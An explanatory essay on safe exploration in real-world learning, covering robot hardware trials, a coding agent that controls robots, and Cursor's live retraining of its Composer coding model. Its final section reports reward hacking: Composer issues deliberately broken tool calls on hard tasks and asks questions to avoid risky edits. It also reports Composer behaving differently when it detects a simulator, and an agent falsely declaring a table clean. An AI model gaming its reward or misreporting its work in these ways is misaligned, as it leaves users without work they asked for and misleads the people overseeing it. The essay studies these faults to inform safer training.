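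A leg broke during one trial. A screw was missing, which may have put extra load on the leg. The researchers had 3D-printed the legs and body and used off-the-shelf motors, so they were able to repair the leg within ten minutes and continue the trial. During development, they had also seen cracked leg housings, a broken hip cover and worn plastic gears. The most common interruption was the robot getting tangled in its power and data cables, which meant someone had to pause the trial and free it.

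Training on hardware involved wear and faults that few simulators would include, and some of the wear changed the task while the robot was learning it. Walking wore holes in the robot's feet, so the team fitted printed rubbery socks. The feet also ground fine dust from the wooden floor, which changed the friction. Vibration seems to have loosened a power connector enough to interrupt communication with the motors, and the team found this fault only with an oscilloscope.

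The robot survived mainly because its designers had expected rough treatment. Its joints could not move far enough for the legs to hit each other, and its motors were larger than a robot of its size would normally need. Standing on two legs takes about 0.66 newton-metres of torque at each knee, and the knee motors can sustain about 0.82. The cheaper version, whose parts cost about $500 instead of $2,200, needs 0.54 newton-metres, but its motors can sustain only 0.28. In a stress test with a heavy load, one of its knee motors overheated and shut down after about half an hour. The cheaper robot still learned to walk in all five of its trials, so the larger motors improved durability rather than learning.

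Training on the hardware caused wear, but it let the robot learn from the real floor and its real legs. Lupu and colleagues also trained policies in a simulator and ran them on the robot. All of these walked in the right direction, but the policy that was fastest in simulation was only sixth fastest on the real robot. In earlier attempts, some policies had earned high rewards by jittering the feet rapidly, which moved the simulated robot forward but not the real one.

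During learning, performance occasionally dropped to almost nothing before recovering, both in simulation and on the robot, and the researchers do not know why. This wastes time with a small robot on a laboratory floor, but a larger machine that suddenly lost a skill it had shown for hours could surprise people who had begun to rely on it.

### Twenty hours with D'Kitty

In an earlier, longer experiment, described in *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) trained D'Kitty, a compact four-legged robot with 12 joints, for 20 hours over three days. The program generated its own reward rather than being given a particular task. The reward was high when the robot moved in many different ways and the program could predict where each would take it. The robot learned to stay upright within the first hour, developed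 a regular gait after five or six hours, and could reliably move in several directions after about 16 hours.

Random exploration strained the hardware, so the team had to tighten screws and sometimes replace motors. They found that capping the power setting at about half its maximum made replacing motors unnecessary.

The robots also became more hazardous in one respect as they improved. Two of them shared a walled area 4 metres square, and they became more likely to collide as they learned to move better. The team removed one about two-fifths of the way through. The remaining robot soon needed more room too, so the team enlarged the area as far as they could, then shortened each attempt from 200 steps to 60, until the short attempts began to interfere with learning. Safety early in training is therefore little evidence of safety later, because a robot that can barely move can do little damage.

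Maintenance and other interruptions took up much of the experiment. The robots collected about 300,000 steps, only a little over eight hours of movement at ten steps a second.

### Limits on movement, force and space

Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collected lessons from several years of robot projects at Google. The simplest safeguards they describe limit how the robot can move:

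- Smoother actions: the program filters out sudden changes, or adds noise that varies gradually instead of jumping at every step.
- A limited workspace: for a robot arm that picks objects from a bin, the program generates possible movements and rejects any that would leave the space above the bin. It checks them against a geometric model of the arm and its surroundings, and it can also limit the arm's speed.
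- Force and torque limits: a sensor at the end of the arm detects an impact and stops the movement. Other checks shut the robot down if a motor draws too much power or produces too much torque.

Smoother noise reduces the jumps that strain a joint's gears. Suppose the noise added to a joint angle has standard deviation σ. If the noise is independent at every step, it typically changes by σ√2, or about 1.4σ, from one step to the next. If successive values have correlation ρ, the typical change is σ√(2(1 − ρ)), which is about 0.32σ when ρ is 0.95. The joint explores the same range of angles over time, but the jumps are less than a quarter as large. The Open Ant had similar protection when it learned with SARSA(λ), because even its random choices were half-second movements that the researchers had designed.

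A limited workspace is an action constraint, but it relies on a geometric model that includes only what the engineers put in it, not the loose objects in the bin. The force sensor compensates by reacting after the arm touches something. In the data the learning program receives, the arm moved less far than commanded.

These limits suit slow tasks where stopping is safe. Walking is different because each step depends on the next one. Even a series of small, smooth commands can tip a robot over, and stopping halfway through a step may make it fall.

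### A controller that takes over near a fall

For walking robots, Google used a second controller that could catch the robot. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, tested this on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that weighs 12.7 kg. Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, compares the method to training wheels on a child's bicycle. It works as follows:

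1. The learning policy controls the robot while sensors measure the height, tilt and speed of its body.
2. A recovery controller takes over if any reading crosses a threshold. For the A1, the thresholds were a body height below 20 cm or above 30 cm, a tilt of more than about 15 degrees, a sideways speed above 0.5 metres per second, or a roll faster than about 29 degrees per second.
3. The recovery controller tries to bring the robot to a stable stand.
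4. Control returns to the learning policy. In most of the simulated tests, this happened only if a simple model of the robot predicted that the policy would stay clear of the thresholds for the next 0.16 seconds. The real robot had too little computing time for such forecasts, so the recovery controller kept control for one second instead.
5. The program subtracts a penalty from the reward for every step under recovery control, so the policy learns to avoid needing it.

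The thresholds are observation constraints, but crossing one was not yet a failure, because the researchers counted a fall only when the body dropped below 10 cm. BCOOLER's fallback controller could wait until the plant had broken a limit, but a robot can fall in a fraction of a second, so its recovery controller has to act before it falls.

The A1 learned three skills with this method:

| Skill | Training on the robot | Falls | Steps under recovery control |
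|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with less energy | 45 minutes | 0 | 20%, falling to almost none |
| Walking with the feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% in the first round |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 | 82.5%, falling to 67.5% |

Without the recovery controller, the standard learning methods could not complete the ten attempts needed for one policy update before the robot fell. The first two results are therefore impressive. The third is weaker, even though that policy had already been trained in a simulator. The robot fell about once every seven minutes, and the recovery controller was still controlling it for two-thirds of the steps at the end.

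To set the thresholds, the team ran a random policy on the real A1 and adjusted them until they prevented falls. The table would also leave out any falls during this tuning. For recovery, the team used a conventional controller that engineers had tuned in simulation, because it worked better on the real robot than a learned one. The learning policy was safe largely because the team already had a controller that could keep the robot standing.

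Stronger protection against falls left the robot less opportunity to learn. In simulated training on the narrow walk, the robot fell 551 times on average when the program made no forecast before returning control. When it forecast 0.32 seconds ahead, the robot fell 204 times, but the recovery controller was in use almost twice as often. Stricter speed thresholds did not clearly reduce falls further, and the strictest more than halved the final reward. An older method, Recovery RL, also prevented falls in the first round of the narrow walk on the real robot, but it did so by keeping the recovery policy in control for 75.6% of the steps, so the robot was mostly practising recovery.

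Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their recovery controller could still fail to save the robot. *SafeExplorer* (2026) treats balancing safety against learning as hardest when the recovery policy often fails, but tests its method only on simulated robots.

### Resets by machine and by hand

After most attempts, a robot or its surroundings must return to a suitable starting point. A simulator does this instantly, but on real hardware the reset can be as difficult as the task itself, and it often determines how much the robot can explore.

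The Google team had the A1 walk back to its starting position by itself. Lupu and colleagues avoided most resets by reversing the direction that earned reward whenever the Open Ant crossed the edge of its circle, so the robot learned to turn back and nobody had to carry it. D'Kitty was harder to reset. A scripted routine for getting up was slow and did not work from every position, so the team also tried having a person set the robot upright while the program paused. Sometimes the program wrongly detected that the robot was ready and started too early.

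Ibarz and colleagues describe how much difference automatic resets make. Google's grasping robots worked above bins with raised sides, so when a robot opened its gripper, the object dropped back into the bin and the next attempt could begin. One person could look after seven robots running day and night, and the team gathered about 500,000 attempts over a few months. In two other projects, people did the resets. In one, they carried a walking robot back whenever it reached the end of a 5-metre workspace, and in the other they put a hockey puck back in front of a robot's stick. Both projects stopped because the people doing this began to feel back pain, after only a few hours of data and fewer than 1,000 attempts.

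Some actions cannot be undone. A robot learning to cut paper or weld metal uses up material with each attempt, so a person or another robot must keep bringing more.

Automatic resets let a robot explore without anyone watching, so faults can go unnoticed for longer. Ibarz and colleagues found that wear on one robot's gripper fingers reduced a policy's success rate by 5% in as few as 800 grasps. On another occasion, the ceiling lights had been switching off at night, and the robots had kept collecting almost black images.

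### Cautious policies on a race car

A recovery controller only keeps a robot on its feet, while the policy priors that Wendl and colleagues use can also complete the robot's task. Their cautious policy completes it, though not very well, and takes over when the learning agent's forecast cost reaches the budget.

They tested this on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car received a new command 60 times a second, and delays in its steering and in the cameras that tracked it made the car hard to predict. The cautious policy came from a simulator based on the physics of the car. The team repeated the training on the real car five times. By the end of training, the new policy earned on average roughly twice the cautious policy's reward. It stayed within the cost limit throughout.

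The agent improved partly because it practised between drives in a model it had learned. Each practice drive ended where the cautious policy would have taken over on the real car, and the agent then received a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. It therefore learned to keep control when it could do better than that policy and to accept a takeover when it could not. The Google robot, by contrast, received a fixed penalty for every step under recovery control, whether or not the takeover was useful.

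Vignola and colleagues used a similar car, with a starting policy trained on recorded drives. Their program trains several models of the car that all fit the data reasonably well, and a new policy must stay within the cost limit in all of them. If the limit is 6 and three models predict costs of 2, 3 and 10, the program rejects the policy because the third prediction exceeds the limit, even though the average is 5. On the real car, their method stayed within its limit in all three runs, while a version that checked the average had higher costs during training.

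These policies handle many more measurements than a few magnet settings, which is progress on the problem that made the accelerator methods hard to extend. The safety they offer is still fairly weak. Vignola and colleagues measured cost as the energy the car lost in collisions and limited its expected total over a drive, so a policy could bump a tyre lightly and still count as safe. That is reasonable for a toy-sized car and a tyre. Both teams used groups of neural networks to estimate uncertainty on the real car, and it is hard to confirm that these meet the conditions of the safety proofs. The attempts were separate drives, which Vignola and colleagues say effectively requires manual resets.

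### One demonstration in place of a supervisor

People can also supply the missing knowledge while a robot learns. In a method called HIL-SERL, a person watches a robot arm and steers it by remote control when it gets stuck or moves somewhere unsafe. The program stores these corrections and learns from them, so each one prevents a problem and shows the robot what to do instead. But someone has to watch all the time. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that such supervisors get tired, react inconsistently and are expensive.

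Their system, AutoSERL, replaces the person with rules based on one recorded demonstration:

- The program compares the arm's position with a section of the demonstration that moves forward over time. If the arm is more than 2 cm away, the program steers it back, unless this would take it to an earlier part of the path.
- If the arm makes less than 5 mm of progress over 20 steps near the object, the program treats it as stuck. It moves the arm to a safe point and replays the next part of the demonstration.
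- Once the arm completes the task with fewer than ten interventions, the program switches off all this help.

Liu and colleagues tried the system on six tasks and recorded how long each method took to reach 50 successes in 50 tests:

| Task | AutoSERL (minutes) | HIL-SERL, with a person (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 | 6 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 | 8 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
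| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 |

With the same training time as AutoSERL, an earlier method that started with 20 demonstrations but received no help during training succeeded in at most 20 of 50 tests on any task, and in none on four of the tasks. One demonstration of inserting the power plug took 99 steps, but the policy that learned from it needed 54, so the robot was not just copying.

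The experiments also show that a badly designed safeguard can hurt performance. When the team kept the steering but removed the recovery rule, which freed the arm when it was stuck, the robot did worse than with no help, because the steering sometimes led it into positions where it was likely to get stuck. When they left the help on throughout the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined, partly because the policy came to depend on the corrections. The help therefore had to end, but the program ended it after a single successful attempt with few interventions, and this also switched off the recovery rule.

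These results are better evidence of saved labour than of safety, since they cover successes and minutes rather than collisions or repairs. People still had to judge whether each attempt succeeded. With only one demonstration, the program has one way to recover, and Liu and colleagues say it cannot deal effectively with tasks that go wrong in many different ways.

### A safety driver and a drone that crashed

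In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a full-sized car to follow a lane using images from a single camera. A safety driver took control when the car was about to make a mistake, which ended the trial. The reward was the distance the car had travelled by then, so the driver's interventions both kept the car safe and provided its training signal.

The driver could recognise a bad situation on sight, so nobody had to list every way a car can leave a lane, the kind of task that had caused BCOOLER's engineers so much trouble. But the signal records the driver's judgement rather than what would have happened without an intervention. A nervous driver ends some trials that would have gone well, and the program learns to avoid harmless manoeuvres. A slow driver lets the car get closer to an accident before the program receives any warning. And since the driver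 prevents the accidents, the data contain no examples of how a real one develops.

Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, collected those examples. They let a cheap drone fly indoors until it hit something, and repeated this about 11,500 times. They labelled images from early in each flight, when the drone was still far from the obstacle, as safe and images from just before the crash as dangerous. A neural network learned to distinguish them, and the drone could then steer towards the view that looked safer.

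The drone experiment used self-supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. The crashes labelled the images automatically, and the drone did not adjust its policy to increase a reward. The flights were still exploratory, since the drone took actions with unknown results so that a program could learn from them. Ibarz and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of learning from experience how likely a future action is to be unsafe. A recovery policy or a safety driver could use such a prediction, but both tend to prevent the crashes that would provide its training data.

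The main difference between the experiments is who bears the consequences of a failure. When the drone crashed, the researchers had to repair it or buy a cheap replacement, a risk they had chosen to take. If a car crashed while learning, it could hurt the driver or a passer-by who had never agreed to the experiment. The Open Ant is closer to the drone, since fixing a broken leg took only a printed part and ten minutes. This difference, much more than the learning algorithm, is why 11,500 crashes were a sensible way to collect data with the drone, while a single crash would have been unacceptable with the car.

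A safeguard can also shift harm to someone else. People protected Google's walking robot experiment by carrying the robot back to its starting point, and they hurt their backs doing it.

Human supervision works well when failures are expensive and easy to recognise, but it limits how much a machine can explore. Spending one minute on each of the drone's 11,500 crashes would have taken a person about 190 hours, almost five working weeks. Approving individual actions would be even slower. SAC, for example, sent the Open Ant 2,000 random commands in four minutes. One person can watch several robots at once, as at Google's grasping bins, but then pays less attention to each.

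The limit also restricts what an experiment can reveal about safety. If one attempt in 1,000 ends in a serious failure, a closely supervised project that stops after 1,000 attempts could easily end without one. The same robot would have about 500 serious failures if it then ran unattended for 500,000 attempts.

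## A language-model agent that learned by trial on real robots

RAX (Robot Agent eXploration) learns by writing software, whereas the Open Ant and Google's walking robots learned by adjusting the numbers in a policy. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connected Claude Code, a general coding agent, to two real robots. For each task, they gave it a short written instruction and the robot's tools, but no demonstrations, object models or trained policy. The agent tried out movements, wrote programs to do the task and kept the ones that worked.

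The agent explores, but this isn't reinforcement learning in the strict sense, because no numerical reward adjusts a policy. Instead, the agent judges from its own measurements whether it has succeeded. Nobody could list its possible actions in advance, because a program can combine the robot's movements in any order.

### Learning while the model stays the same

The weights of the language model never change. What changes is a collection of files that the agent reads when it starts work. It fills them in four steps:

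1. Direct control. The agent looks at camera images and commands one short movement at a time until it completes the task.
2. Programming. It turns what worked into a program that measures the scene, plans the movements and checks the result of each stage.
3. Testing. It runs the program on new layouts, steps in when something fails and corrects the code.
4. Storage. It writes notes on what worked and what failed. A program enters the shared skill library only after it has completed its task without help, and the record of that run goes in with it.

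One task was to open an air fryer's drawer, put a banana inside and close it. The first success took 72 minutes of reasoning and coding and less than three minutes of robot time. A later run of the finished program took 18 seconds of computing.

In later sessions, the agent reused and revised the programs in its library. To tidy a corner of a laboratory, it combined programs for moving a chair, stacking cups, lifting a bucket and carrying a box. After two failed grasps, it changed the chair program to reach 4 cm further.

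Other groups have built similar systems. In *PyRUA-REAL*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) also kept the model fixed and stored facts, records of past attempts and programs. Their two-armed robot averaged 91% success on eight tasks, counting attempts made while the programs were still changing.

### The boundary around the hardware

In RAX, the agent writes and runs its programs in an isolated container. It cannot modify the backend, which contains the robot's drivers, motor controllers, sensors and safety checks. The agent and its programs can move the robot only by sending commands through a fixed set of tools.

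Before each movement, the backend checks whether the command would take the robot outside its workspace, exceed its joint limits or risk making it hit itself. It refuses a command that breaks a limit and reports which one, so the agent can try something else. The robot moves only while an operator has it armed, and disarming it stops all movement immediately. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for an arm on a table or a robot on wheels.

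The agent's programs have their own safeguard, an exception named Unsure. A program raises it when it cannot interpret the scene or find a plan, and control returns to the agent. In one task, an operator hid a cube under one of four cups and shuffled them. In the ninth trial, the operator dropped the cube into an upright cup and then turned the cup over. The program had no code for this case, so it stopped without moving the robot. The agent added a detector for it, tested the detector on earlier recordings and resumed the trial, and the robot found the cube.

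An exception helps only if the program checks for the condition that has changed. In a simulated test, a program written for a cabinet on one side of the table was run with the cabinet on the other side. It failed in all 50 layouts. In 38, it detected that the drawer was missing and stopped at the first step, but in the other 12 it continued past that step.

### How much it explored, and the results

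In simulation, an exploration budget capped the number of attempts the agent could make, including full rehearsals of its program. Larger budgets generally helped. On seven tasks with a simulated humanoid, average success rose from 52% with 2 attempts per task to 81% with 32. Such a budget limits the number of attempts, but one attempt can contain many movements, any of which might do damage.

For the real robots, Huang and colleagues report the number of trials but no fixed budgets. The first five tasks below used a Franka FR3 arm, and the last used a Rainbow RB-Y1, a wheeled robot with a torso and two arms.

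| Task | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cube under shuffled cups | 12 | Three successes in a row without help; several later trials needed fixes when the operator changed the game |
| Put a banana in an air fryer | 10 | Four successes without help |
| Wipe up soy sauce with a wet towel | 13, including resumed runs | Last two removed the stain in one pass without help |
| Insert three metal pegs into holes | Not given | All three fitted with 0.1 mm clearance, under supervision |
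| Rebuild a tower of seven wooden pieces | 15 | Final assembly took 11 minutes without help |
| Tidy a laboratory corner in six stages | 3 | All six stages completed each time, with an operator involved throughout |

These are impressive results for so few trials, but the counts are far too small to establish a low accident rate. Huang and colleagues took the resets and interventions from the agent's own notes, so incidents the agent missed may not have been counted.

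Besides resetting the scene, the operators gave advice such as "lift first", restarted equipment after faults and caught a mistake when the agent declared a streaky table clean. During peg insertion, the agent dragged the whole board while lifting a jammed peg, so the operator taped the board down.

### Three mishaps and the rules that followed

In the first full tidying trial, the RB-Y1 turned on the spot and the rear of its base hit a cabinet. The agent had planned this turn itself, step by step. From then on, it checked every base movement against the whole area the base would sweep.

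A turn can be unsafe even when its start and end positions are clear. Suppose a rectangular base extends 35 cm behind its turning point and 28 cm to each side, so its rear corners are about 45 cm from that point. The base is clear of a cabinet 40 cm behind the turning point before and after a quarter turn, but a rear corner hits the cabinet during the turn. The agent's new rule covers all mistakes of this kind, provided the agent has measured its surroundings correctly.

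On another occasion, the RB-Y1 lifted a bucket while squatting, which overloaded a wrist and stopped the robot. The operator told the agent to make the robot stand up before lifting. This solved the problem, and the agent added the instruction to its bucket skill. The backend was meant to check the load on the robot's joints, but Huang and colleagues do not explain why it allowed this lift. Perhaps the check did not include the bucket's weight. The stored rule is also much narrower than the one about turning, since it gives little indication of which other loads or postures would strain the wrist.

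The third mishap happened on the second air-fryer run, when the Franka arm took an unusual posture and its elbow hit a camera, triggering a safety stop. The agent then made it a rule to use more natural postures and keep the arm away from the cameras. It later refused to pick up a banana because the forearm would have passed within about 1 cm of the same camera, and it asked the operator to move the banana. Here the rule probably prevented a second collision.

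The first collision had also moved the camera, but the system still reported its old position, so later measurements from it would have been wrong. The agent compared images from before and after the collision and corrected the position to within a few millimetres. A second camera had moved too far to correct, so the agent stopped using it.

### Which limits were there beforehand

| Limit | Where it came from | In force before the mishap? |
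|---|---|---|
| Movement only while the operator has armed the robot | Backend | Yes |
| Workspace, joint limits and self-collision | Backend | Yes |
| Joint load on the RB-Y1 | Backend | Yes, but a wrist still overloaded |
| Clearance around the turning base | Agent | No |
| Standing up before lifting the bucket | Operator, then stored by the agent | No |
| Natural arm postures, away from the cameras | Agent | No |

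Most of the backend's limits are action constraints on the robot's own body. Avoiding a cabinet during a turn is an observation constraint, because whether the robot hits it also depends on the room. The backend could preview a movement, but only on a model of the robot without its surroundings.

Engineers could have added a check for the base in advance. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot system called Thea, in which software takes a fresh sensor reading before the base moves and blocks the movement if no direction is clear. The language model cannot skip this check. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes coding agents that also learned on real robots, but within a safe region that people had defined. Leaving that region ended the attempt and triggered an automatic reset, so an agent could learn from a violation before the arm hit anything outside.

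A rule's effectiveness also depends on where it is stored. The agent cannot change the backend, but it writes and edits its own notes and programs. A rule in those files works only if the agent applies it, including when the agent controls the robot directly instead of running a stored program.

In *SafeHarness*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to move objects without touching an obstacle. The agents often restated the rule and then hit the obstacle. In simulated scenes with the obstacle close to the target, an agent using GPT-6 Astra left it undisturbed in 51% of episodes. With a library of stored skills, the agent completed more tasks but left the obstacle undisturbed in only 19% of episodes. The skills came from scenes without obstacles, and the agent replayed them without accounting for the new rule.

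Xu and colleagues added checks outside the language model. One rejected any route that passed within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it, and another chose a safer side for grasping. These checks raised the figure to 93%. On a real arm with GPT-5.5, similar checks raised the figure from 45% to 83% over 40 trials. RAX's skills check their preconditions, which should help, but a successful run in one room is weak evidence that a skill is safe in another.

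Some hazards are missing from the information an agent receives. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) studied a simulated arm whose agent improved by rewriting its own rules and facts. The arm touched the table seven times on the test tasks, always under an improved version of the rules. Each time, the part of the finger that touched the table was 12 mm below the tip position that the tools reported. The agent had no measurement of this part, so Yang and Xu conclude that the software that moves the arm has to enforce the clearance between the finger and the table.

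Huang and colleagues also found that untested lessons can make performance worse. With its original rules, the agent passed 42 of 99 test episodes. A simpler method that kept every new lesson passed only 24 after four rounds, while the five runs that adopted lessons after testing passed between 60 and 84. RAX tests a skill by running it without help. A safety rule is harder to test because a realistic test may recreate the danger. Huang and colleagues describe no separate test for the rules added after the mishaps.

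### The price of the first accident

A rule learned from a collision can prevent only later collisions. Suppose there are 20 kinds of accident, and each movement has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing each kind. An agent that learns nothing from accidents has about 20 in its first 1,000 movements and 200 in 10,000. An agent that writes a perfect rule after each accident has about 13 in the first 1,000 movements and at most 20 in total. The rules prevent many accidents in the long run, but they don't delay the first one, which happens after about 50 movements on average for both agents.

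Learning this way is therefore reasonable only where people can tolerate the first accident of each kind. In these experiments, the robot pushed a cabinet and knocked cameras out of place. If a person had been standing where the cabinet was, the same turn would have hit them, and the new rule would have come too late to protect them.

A simulator can let an agent learn from early accidents without damaging a robot. The agent learned to walk a simulated humanoid over a bar partly by falling, and any of those falls could have broken something on a real one. It found that all 27 crossings had succeeded when the rear foot started less than 35.5 cm from the bar, but that 4 of 13 had ended in a fall when the foot started between 35.5 and 42 cm away. It used this pattern to choose a safer starting position, and in the final test the humanoid crossed without falling in all 59 logged episodes.

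### How blind the trials were

The case for RAX is that its agent starts with broad general knowledge. The Open Ant began with random movements, but RAX's agent spent most of its time on the air fryer task measuring and planning. It wrote 23 analysis scripts over 44 minutes before its first grasp, according to 智东西's *清华姚班、哈佛学霸，让机器人自己写代码、练技能，终于不用人手把手带了* (2026), a Chinese press report. It then pulled the drawer out in 3 cm steps. To find the surface of a transparent board, it lowered the closed gripper 1.5 mm at a time until the force sensor registered contact.

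*Getting out of the way* (Bercik, 2026) describes similar caution in a hobbyist's project. Bercik connected a coding agent to a $415 robot arm, and the two began with very small movements. Early on, they also spent a lot of time on software that would cut the power if a motor overloaded. This protection came before any accident, unlike the RB-Y1's rule about lifting.

Part of RAX's caution came from people, whose standard instructions told the agent to look first and explore with small moves. The air-fryer task also included a warning to be careful about force. It is hard to tell how cautious the agent would have been without this advice.

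An agent also has to use its general knowledge when it plans. A language model can surely explain that the back of a vehicle swings out in a turn, yet the agent still drove the robot's base into a cabinet. A newer model did not solve the problem for Xu and colleagues. With the same stored skills and no outside checks, GPT-6 Astra left the obstacle undisturbed in 34% of all simulated episodes, compared with 44% for the older GPT-5.5.

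The agent's trials were clearly far better informed than random motion, and this probably prevented many accidents. The number is unknown because Huang and colleagues did not run a less informed explorer on the same real tasks.

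## A coding assistant retrained on its users' reactions every few hours

In March 2026, Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, described retraining the model behind its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. RAX's agent, by contrast, rewrote its notes and programs while its language model stayed fixed.

According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer can edit files, run commands and search the web, so nobody can list its possible actions in advance. It learns most of its skills on simulated coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor added live training because engineers can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully but find it much harder to simulate the programmer.

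### From a reaction to a new version

Each cycle has five steps:

1. Users work with the current version, and the editor records how they respond.
2. A program converts these responses into rewards. A cycle draws on billions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.
3. The training program adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, to check that it has not become significantly worse.
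5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it, and the next cycle begins.

Cursor keeps Composer's reward formula private, but it published a simplified one for Tab, an earlier system that suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p). This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when p is lower.

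Tab's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

### Why each release is an experiment

A language model picks each token at random, according to probabilities that its weights determine, so it may answer the same request in different ways. Training makes the answers that score well more likely. Developers don't have to add noise, as CERN's engineers did to their magnet settings, because the model's output already varies. Each new version is also a trial, since nobody knows how users will react until they use it.

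In a simulator, the model can attempt one task 16 or 128 times so that the training program can compare the results, but it gets only one attempt at a real request. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for the training, points out that a failed simulated attempt wastes some computer time, while a failed live one gives a user a bad experience. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, adds that a model has to be good before live training can start, because people would not use a bad one and so would give it no feedback. Simulated training thus provides the prior knowledge required for safe exploration.

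Most bad edits are easy to undo because a programmer can reject them. But Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so a fault in one response per million would occur about 400 times daily. An agent that runs commands can also do things that are harder to reverse, and keeping it within its intended boundary is a separate problem.

### Why the data must be fresh

Cursor releases new versions so often mainly to keep its data on-policy, meaning that the data comes from the same version that is being trained. The training method uses the data to estimate how a small change in the weights would alter the average reward, and the estimate is correct only for the version that produced the data.

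Suppose the old version makes a risky type of edit on half of its tasks, and training cuts this to a tenth. The old records then contain five times as many of these edits as the new version would make. Training on those records as if they came from the new version would keep discouraging an edit that had already become rare. Jackson and colleagues give this overshooting as one reason for avoiding old data.

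A standard correction is to record the probability of each action and use it to reweight the data, as do the production systems described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. In the example, each risky edit would count for 0.1/0.5, or a fifth. But an action that the old version took 1% of the time and the new one takes 50% would get a weight of 50, so a few records could dominate the update.

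Training Composer requires continual exploration on users, because every on-policy update needs fresh data from a new release. Google's server-floor controller, by contrast, made random moves for three hours and then stopped.

### Small gains in the A/B tests

Cursor evaluated the method on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%.

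Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users, the length of the tests or the margins of error. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, so they are better evidence that training changed the model as intended than that users' software improved.

A model can raise the share of edits that users keep by attempting fewer hard ones. Suppose 80 of 100 requests are easy and users keep 90% of those edits, while 20 are hard and users keep half. Users then keep 82 of 100 edits, or 82%. If the model asks a question instead of editing on ten of the hard requests, they keep 77 of 90, or about 86%, although the model has done less useful work. Nothing indicates that this explains Cursor's results, but Composer did learn to avoid hard edits at one point.

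### Broken tool calls on hard tasks

Composer acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests for actions such as reading a file or running a command. Sometimes a call is invalid and the tool cannot run. Cursor's training program originally discarded examples where this happened, which probably seemed like sensible data cleaning.

Composer then learned to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a broken call avoided the negative reward that a failed attempt with valid calls could bring.

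Jackson and colleagues describe the model's broken calls as deliberate, but the training rule could produce them without any plan. Suppose on some type of hard task the model makes a valid attempt 98% of the time and a broken call 2%. Most valid attempts fail, and each failure makes valid attempts slightly less likely. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so broken calls become more likely, even though training never rewarded one. Because the program discarded every broken call, nothing pushed their probability back down.

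The team fixed the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not say how the team noticed it. The fault was in a data filter rather than the reward formula, so checking the formula alone would not have revealed it.

### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. When it asked the user a clarifying question instead, it wrote no code that could be penalized. It learned to ask questions when an edit was risky.

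Tab's simplified formula shows how this can happen. An edit with a 20% chance of acceptance would earn an average of 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.8, or −0.05, while a question would earn 0, so asking would be the better choice. The formula was meant to make Tab withhold suggestions that were unlikely to be accepted, because unwanted suggestions are distracting, but a user who asks an agent to fix a bug wants the bug fixed.

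Under Tab's formula, the incentive reverses once the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Composer's reward had a quirk that kept the incentive from ever reversing. Jackson and colleagues do not explain the quirk, but they write that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if left alone. The team caught the decline by monitoring and stabilised the rate by changing the reward function, but they have not published the new function.

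This fault was harder to recognise than a broken tool call, because a clarifying question is often the right response to a vague request. A user who gets one can't tell that the model now asks these questions more often than it did last week, so the decline was visible only in aggregate.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Cursor concedes that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because any step from data collection to the reward calculation may contain a flaw. But it argues that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulator just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and will object, so each attempted hack in effect alerts Cursor to a flaw.

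The argument is partly convincing. Cassano says that Composer can sometimes tell when it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks that would earn a better reward in the simulation. Live training gives no reward for tricks that work only in a simulator. Users also immediately notice some faults, such as code that does not run, and Composer currently gets their feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

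It is much weaker for faults that users notice late or never. If Composer writes code with a security hole and the user keeps it, the edit counts as a success because nobody has found the hole. If someone finds it 30 days later, Cursor could by then have released up to 144 newer versions, and training could have rewarded similar code in all of them. Jackson and colleagues say that a better score means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want, but an hour of feedback cannot capture what users will want from the code in a year.

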